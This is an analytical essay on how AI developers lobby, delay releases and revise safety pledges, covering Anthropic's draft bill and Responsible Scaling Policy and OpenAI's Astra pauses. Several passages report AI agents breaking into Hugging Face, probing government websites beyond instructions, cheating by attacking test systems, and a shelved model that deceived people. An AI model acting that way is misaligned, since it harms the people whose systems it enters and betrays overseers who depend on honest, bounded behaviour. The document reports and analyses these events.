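Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on October 16, 2026. The 37-page draft does not name the company, but Cimino, Anthropic's federal affairs chief, confirmed that it came from Anthropic.

The draft would have put the Department of Commerce in charge of regulating the most powerful models. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers would have had to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to grade their models every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could have suspended a dangerous model for an initial 45 days. The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

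In return, it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI safety, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. States could have kept their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override state laws, though an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done so for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

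Critics objected most to four other provisions:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a court that gave no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The court had to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
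- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Cimino replied that Anthropic wants Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the company would revise the override provision so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the government could abuse a power as substantial as blocking, so courts should apply a meaningful test, but not one so strict that the government could never use it. The draft had copied its definition of catastrophic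 risk from California law, and Cimino was open to lowering the threshold in that definition.

Cimino compared the blocking power to the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because officials enforcing that law can get a temporary order before the employer can respond. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

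Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse after its clashes with the administration over military use and foreign customers. A company that sincerely worried about catastrophe might still want a judge involved. But fear of abuse does not explain why evaluators could certify themselves, or why the court had to weigh only the harms of blocking. Those provisions would have helped Anthropic without protecting it from a hostile president.

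### Chip export controls

Developers have also lobbied over which countries may buy advanced AI chips. In 2025 Anthropic asked the US government to keep and tighten a Biden-era rule that limited chip exports to most of the world, and to spend more on catching smugglers. Amodei has argued that such controls help keep authoritarian governments from leading in AI. OpenAI also supported controls, but put more emphasis on getting other countries to build on American AI. Google, which sells cloud services, wanted looser limits and told the White House that the rule placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. Meta lobbied mainly to keep export controls from applying to open models.

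Anthropic's support for chip export controls serves its interests, since the controls hold back Chinese rivals. The company also backed the proposed GAIN AI Act, which would have helped it as a customer by making chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

Anthropic's sales policy is better evidence of its concern about China. In September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. An executive said this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The policy was voluntary, and any customers it turned away could go to OpenAI or Google.

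### Three readings of support for regulation

A developer may support regulation because it is sincerely worried about AI, because it wants rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it, or because it expects regulation anyway and hopes a mild law will prevent a strict one. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who gave examples of all three motives. One thought some companies truly shared the goal of protecting the public. Another said a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law, so that competitors have to match them and it spends nothing extra.

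Some clauses would appeal to a company with one of these motives and not to a company with another.

| Clause | Sincere concern | Raising rivals' costs | Heading off stricter rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal duties that leave state laws in place | Support | Support if rivals pay more | Oppose |
| A regulator that can tighten standards later | Support | Support if the company would find them easier to meet | Oppose |
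| An exemption for small developers with weak models | Accept | Oppose | Indifferent |
| A duty beyond what the company already does | Accept | Oppose unless rivals would struggle more | Oppose |
| A power to block models before they do harm | Support, with checks on abuse | Support if it mostly affects rivals | Oppose, or set a very high bar |

The evidence that companies lobby to raise rivals' costs is weak, at least for safety laws. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large developers and mostly requires paperwork that they can easily afford. Only three of the experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Raising rivals' costs better explains lobbying for export controls, because the costs of those controls fall mainly on Chinese developers and American chipmakers.

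OpenAI's record fits the third reading best. It opposed SB 1047 without objecting to any provision, asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and in 2026 supported a state bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for critical harms. A sincere preference for national rules could explain its opposition to SB 1047 but not its support for SB 3444. Meta's record is easier to interpret because the company has seldom claimed to want strict rules. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU code and funded candidates who agreed with it, all consistent with its public position. Google's requests are too hard to trace to support a firm conclusion.

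Anthropic's record is mixed. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have protected Anthropic from those laws, and the company endorsed SB 53 when the larger developers did not. A company with sincere concerns is more likely to take these positions than one without them. But SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. Anthropic's own draft bill would override state laws, deny the regulator any power to update standards, and set a high bar for blocking a model. A company trying to prevent stricter rules would make the same choices.

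The revision that Cimino promised will help distinguish between the two explanations. Letting Commerce set standards for evaluators would limit Anthropic's freedom somewhat but would not give a hostile administration an easy way to shut the company down. If Anthropic still leaves that power out, fear of government abuse will be a poor explanation for the omission.

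## Decisions to release, delay or withhold models

American developers generally don't need anyone's permission to release a model, so a release is better evidence of their priorities than a law they asked for. Because a release has a date, outsiders can check what the company knew at the time. The obvious alternative is to wait, but a company that waits loses sales and *lead time*, the weeks during which no rival offers anything as good.

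The public record is skewed, though. Companies announce delays that make them look careful, and unhappy employees tell journalists about launches that looked rushed. Hardly anyone hears about routine delays, such as a model released two weeks late because of a bug.

### Three hurried launches

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risk in about a week. The company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In its later report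 on the model, OpenAI rated the risk as medium, low enough for release under its own rules. But because it had set the date before it had the results, OpenAI would have had to stop a launch already under way if the results had been bad.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, giving some testers of its reasoning model o3 less than a week. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair reason for a shorter schedule when testers know what they are looking for, but a weaker one when the risk is unexpected abilities like those that took two months to find in GPT-4.

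Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but took about three weeks to publish its *model card*, a report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If so, the delay suggests that Google gave a low priority to informing outsiders, because publishing finished results would have taken little work. The delay is weak evidence of how much testing Google was willing to pay for.

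### Four reasons to wait

Safety is only one reason for holding a model back. The product may be faulty, the company may lack the chips to serve it to everyone, or the company may want publicity and the goodwill of partners who get early access.

| Reason for the delay | How long it lasts | Who has access meanwhile | What changes before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Until the model passes a test or a safeguard works, possibly forever | Nobody, or people who can reduce the danger | Safeguards, or the model's behaviour in safety tests |
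| Unready product | Until quality is acceptable, usually weeks | A varied group of test customers | Reliability and ease of use |
| Shortage of computing power | Until chips arrive or the model becomes cheaper to run | Whoever pays most | Capacity, running cost and price |
| Publicity or privileged access | Until attention fades or the partners have had their head start | Investors, large customers and allies | Very little |

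### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to a post by Amodei covered in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to the Project Glasswing consortium. The AI platform WaveSpeedAI puts the membership at roughly 50 organisations, to which Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits.

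On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Safety best explains this pattern. Most of the early users could repair the flaws that the model found, and the general release came with new safeguards against the danger Anthropic had named. Anthropic also held back the less restricted version, and it still limits that line of models to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

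A shortage of computing power may have contributed. The blog Build Fast with AI reports that Glasswing members paid five times the price of Opus 4.7 once their credits ran out. Fable 5 launched at double the Opus price, a drop that would make sense if Anthropic had found a cheaper way to run the model. But if chips had been the only constraint, Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay the higher price, and it would have had no reason to send cybersecurity and biology requests to the weaker model rather than long or difficult ones.

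The argument that this was privileged access rests on Anthropic's choice of launch partners. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all on the list, and all have invested in Anthropic. Two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could profit from early access. But these companies make or protect widely used software, so a list chosen purely for defence would have included most of them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) adds that maintainers of open-source software also had priority. These maintainers bring in little money. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, which reduced any advantage the first members had.

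The hardest explanation to rule out is that the product was not ready. Partners were already using the preview for real work, but Fable 5 came from a later version of the model, so some of the wait may have been ordinary development.

#### What the wait cost

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Roughly estimating the size of that chunk requires assuming when Anthropic could otherwise have released the model to everyone and when a rival caught up. Anthropic claimed in June that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark, so the second date must be later than that. One candidate is September 3, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

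| Release without the delay | Rival catches up | Lead without the delay | Lead after the delay | Weeks lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early April | September 3 | 21 weeks | 12 weeks | 9 |
| Early April | Mid-July | 14 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 |
| Mid-February | September 3 | 28 weeks | 12 weeks | 16 |

Nine weeks is a better estimate of the time lost than 16, because Anthropic would have spent part of February and March testing the model whatever it planned to do with it. The date used for the rival doesn't change the number of weeks lost, but it does change their share of the lead, which is 43% if the lead was 21 weeks and 64% if it was 14. The table leaves out the government order that took Fable 5 off the market later in June, because that wasn't Anthropic's decision.

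The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged roughly $885 million a week. If a general release in April had raised sales by 5%, a figure assumed for illustration, nine weeks of waiting would have cost about $400 million. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic had no spare chips, because serving new Mythos customers would then have left less computing capacity for existing ones.

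The decision to wait was expensive, even with generous allowances for publicity and goodwill, and a company that sought only leadership would have been less likely to make it. But it doesn't prove that Anthropic had other aims. A cyberattack by a Mythos customer could have cost the company far more than $400 million, so a purely commercial developer with the same view of the danger might also have waited.

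#### Biology safeguards

Unlike a delay, Anthropic's restrictions on biology put the company at a continuing disadvantage. Amodei wrote that they are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that Fable 5 was "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would send some legitimate scientific work to a weaker model.

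Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that the safeguards mainly affect specialists. On a broad test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the same model with its safeguards on, scores 74.6%. Anthropic reports only the Mythos result for protein design. A biologist who designs proteins may therefore have to apply for vetted access or use a competitor's model, while most other customers will notice little difference.

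The safeguards are good evidence that Anthropic takes biological misuse seriously, because they drive away customers it could easily serve. According to Amodei, some users may have sought help with bioweapons from Anthropic's models, and the company stopped them. The application scheme for researchers reduces the commercial cost, but a developer that cared about safety would want one too.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

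OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On August 7, it concluded that the unreleased Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help, and it postponed the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large training run on August 28. If the hold on that run began with the first pause in late July, it lasted about five weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on September 3 and to paying customers some days later, but reserved the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers.

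OpenAI published test results that fit the safety explanation. In one simulation, models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the older model. These figures show that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but not how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks, because they don't compare Astra before and after the delay.

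Publicity is a better explanation for the slowdown than a shortage of chips, because the new monitoring made computing power scarcer. OpenAI badly needed to repair its reputation at the time, and it briefed reporters and called the pause "pacing", a word from a public letter by safety experts. Smaller training runs and work on products continued throughout (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI's safety policy had also committed it to pause development of a model this dangerous, so the company may have been keeping a promise as well as acting on its fears.

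Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI resumed its large training run within about ten days. The engineers may have worked quickly, or the new requirements may have been easier to meet than her remark implied.

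OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, after it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. The second pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop more than once, but it doesn't prove that the August safeguards failed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the incidents to the summer, so some of them may have happened before those safeguards were in place.

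### The model OpenAI shelved

Three days later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

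The decision matched Altman's stated view that safety rather than business pressure had to determine how fast the company moved, which Fortune had reported two weeks earlier in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

Safety and product quality are difficult to separate here, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work either. On November 17, OpenAI launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, and early testers complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing its tasks and gave confusing answers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements but accepted that the experience could be better. OpenAI was therefore willing to ship an imperfect model seven weeks after refusing to ship one that deceived people, which is weak evidence that the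 alignment results mattered in their own right.

The evidence on whether a shortage of computing power explains the decision is mixed. OpenAI released smaller 6.1 models, as a company short of chips would, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the replacement's basic prices were 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, its existing large model. Privileged access doesn't explain the decision, since no group of partners is known to have received the shelved model. The publicity may have helped OpenAI because lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down, although saying that its new model deceives people also reflects badly on the company.

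Shelving the model delayed OpenAI by two to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have launched. For the last eight days of that delay, OpenAI's September model had to compete with Anthropic's new Fable 5.2.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. If a regulator took over such decisions, the public would be better protected against a developer with bad judgement or bad motives. Because delays would then no longer be voluntary, they would reveal less about what developers want.

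### Use inside the company

A developer can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and train the model's successor, so delaying a release need not slow development.

Withholding a model may even help its developer stay ahead. Rivals can't use it in their own research or train their models on its answers, a practice called distillation, and the developer can run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers. If a new model made research 20% faster, nine weeks of internal use would yield almost two extra weeks of progress, and competitors would get none of that benefit until the release. The nine weeks that Anthropic lost with Mythos therefore reduced its commercial lead, but may not have reduced its lead in research.

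A pause in training matters more than a late product to anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI's five-week hold was shorter than the Mythos delay but probably slowed the next generation of models more. OpenAI wrote in August that its measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic has reported nothing similar for Mythos.

Internal use also carries risks, since the Hugging Face break-in involved models under test, not ones serving customers. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools, including inside the company. Its safety overview for Astra, published at the launch, also described an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. A developer that applied such a test strictly would give up research speed as well as sales, but customers and journalists couldn't see it doing so. To use the test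 as evidence of the developer's priorities, outsiders would need to know how often it had blocked a model and for how long.

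## Safety pledges: how far they were kept and how they were rewritten

Outsiders can judge a release decision more easily when the developer wrote down in advance what it would do. Developers have made joint promises to governments, and most of the large American ones have also published a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond if they find them. A company can break such a pledge, or it can rewrite the pledge before it becomes hard to keep. Rewriting is easier to document because anyone can compare the old text with the new one, while proof of a broken pledge is often available only inside the company.

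### Measuring compliance

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made the same eight promises to the Biden White House. These included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting *model weights*, the trained parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

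A zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence, either because the company had done nothing or because it had not disclosed what it did. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. Companies also have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since this would help a thief. Wang and colleagues add that this promise suited some signatories badly because they develop few models. The 17% figure is therefore better evidence of how little the public can verify about the security of model weights than of how secure the weights are.

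Scoring by disclosure can also make a company look better than it should. Press reports and leaks did not count, so OpenAI's refusals to give its superalignment team more computing power, which journalists uncovered in 2024, could not lower its score. The scores also could not be used to tell whether the promises had changed what companies did, because a developer that had always tested its models for dangers got the same credit as one that started because of the pledge.

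*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what developers promise rather than whether they keep to it. It compared 12 companies' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies left themselves free to decide at the critical moment, for example by writing that they "may consider" a pause.

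The low marks are unsurprising, because the researchers judged a young industry by the standards of much older ones. The comparison between the companies is more damaging. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so it is hard to argue that stronger promises are impossible. A developer could reply that each company chose the promises that were easiest for it, and that adopting all of them would be a greater burden than any one company has taken on. This reply is weakest on governance, where matching the best company on every criterion would earn 75% and the median is 20%. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, although naming one costs almost nothing compared with a training run.

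The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as promises. A panel of seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

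The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the panellists share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. These are good reasons to treat the grades cautiously, especially because each panellist chose how to weight the evidence and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because readers can check it against the companies' own texts.

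### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the industry's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability and the matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), was not in place. Its central commitment was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", as quoted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London.

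| Version | Date | Main changes to the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if the safeguards aren't ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Test every six months instead of three; safeguards may drop if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to design the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
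| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more commitment to pause alone; new public risk reports and safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Anthropic notes that it may still choose to pause; its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve outside reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer employees see the full risk reports |

Anthropic mostly kept to the first version. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run other tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses were small, and outsiders would probably not have found them. The company then doubled the interval between tests, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed and poorer tests.

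The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few skilled employees added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but the timing suggests the company was also moving the standard towards what it could meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

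Anthropic did keep the rest of that promise. It put the safeguards in place although it wasn't sure that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and although their filters sometimes block legitimate customers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy, because the work needed help from busy people across the company.

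The timing of version 3.0 is more awkward. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that contained some of the same information, so the change mainly removed the obligation to publish.

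### One plan for Anthropic, another for the industry

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
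| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that users and thieves won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make far worse weapons | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for much stronger attackers |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test Claude's behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that state-backed thieves, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

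For the first capability, Anthropic expects to meet both standards. For the third, its own plan lists activities, while the recommendation describes a result. Anthropic could carry out every activity and still be unable to show that its model is safe, and the policy would not then require it to stop.

Anthropic offered two new kinds of publication in exchange. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of them. One of the two, however, was only to launch some ambitious security projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models, including some that only its staff can use. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, it must explain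 this in the report, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Such a report would be a dated, public admission that competition had affected a safety decision.

An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
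- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which critics of the AI race consider the most likely case. The commitments it has made also require evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic will rarely have that evidence. Karnofsky thinks this part of the policy has little upside or downside as written and describes it as a signal of intentions.

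In July 2026, Anthropic made the first two commitments harder to trigger. They apply only to models above the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross this threshold if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if AI doubles researchers' output just as new ideas become twice as hard to find, progress continues at its old speed and the commitments don't apply. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue. But a developer in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research, which is one of the dangers the policy describes.

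In the same version, however, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This promises very little, but the company's conduct gives it some support. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public in April 2026 even though the policy apparently didn't require it to, since Version 3.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

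### Competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* is a provision that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit competitor clauses in the frameworks of at least six companies.

| Framework | When safeguards may be lower | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
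| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm it rigorously, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | None as specific as OpenAI's |
| Meta, February 2025 | Someone could carry out the same attack without Meta's model | None; the exception is part of the definition of critical risk |

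OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most demanding conditions of the four, but the clause was still a large change. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 it allowed itself to release high-risk models with adequate safeguards, and to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it cited the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity when it slowed work on Astra. That slowdown is the clearest case so far of a developer following its framework when doing so was expensive.

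In February 2025 Google DeepMind published a broader clause, under which its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed the clause in September but kept the argument that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry uses them.

Meta's clause is the easiest to overlook and may be the most permissive. Under its 2025 framework, a model posed a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once a rival had released an equally dangerous model, Meta's own model could hardly meet that definition, so Meta would not need to lower a safeguard or announce a change. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Meta and Google DeepMind had both updated their frameworks, so these clauses are evidence of their positions in 2025.

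OpenAI's condition that it must remain safer than the rival it is reacting to would prevent a downward spiral if every developer adopted it. A company could lower its safeguards only to a level still above its rival's, so the rival could not cite that company as a reason to lower its own. But if one developer had no such rule, all the others could still lower their safeguards to just above its level.

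The law does not clearly limit these changes. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties, so the law may not cover some of their more ambitious promises.

### When lower safeguards leave total risk unchanged

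Anthropic and OpenAI justified their 2025 clauses by arguing that once a careless rival had released a dangerous model, lowering their own safeguards would add little to the danger. Williams and colleagues broke this argument into three steps.

1. The developer must establish that the rival's model really has the dangerous capability. Developers find this hard even with their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A rival's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated.

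2. It must establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside doesn't reveal all of them. Different methods can also give equal protection.

3. It must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

If a developer had an independent 80% chance of getting each of these three steps right, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes would probably also lean toward judging a rival's model dangerous and poorly protected, because a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to think so.

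The third step depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist looking for help with a weapon, total risk stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 people want such help and only 40 have heard of an obscure model that would give it. If a famous chatbot then drops its safeguards, the other 60 can get help too.

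Accidents depend more directly on the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes worsens its users' mental illness, a second one with the same fault harms additional people, and the existence of the first doesn't excuse it. That excuse is weaker still for loss of control. If each careless developer independently has a 1% chance of losing control of its AI, two of them create a risk of about 2% and ten a risk of 9.6%, even though each adds only about one percentage point.

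Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues compare the developers to the owners of five asbestos mines who all employed the same worker, when exposure at any two mines was enough to cause the worker's cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without working at its mine, but some legal systems would hold all of them liable. A developer that had written down the danger and built safeguards against it would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

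These objections apply best to a developer that removes safeguards it already has. In February 2026, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but gave up a promise to add stronger ones, or pause, as its models became more dangerous.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

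Anthropic gave three reasons why the old approach had stopped working. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the future safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

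Karnofsky puts less weight on politics, writing that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by then. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and says their main goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a main goal, according to Karnofsky. METR's first article on the subject proposed an exception for cases in which rivals rushed ahead.

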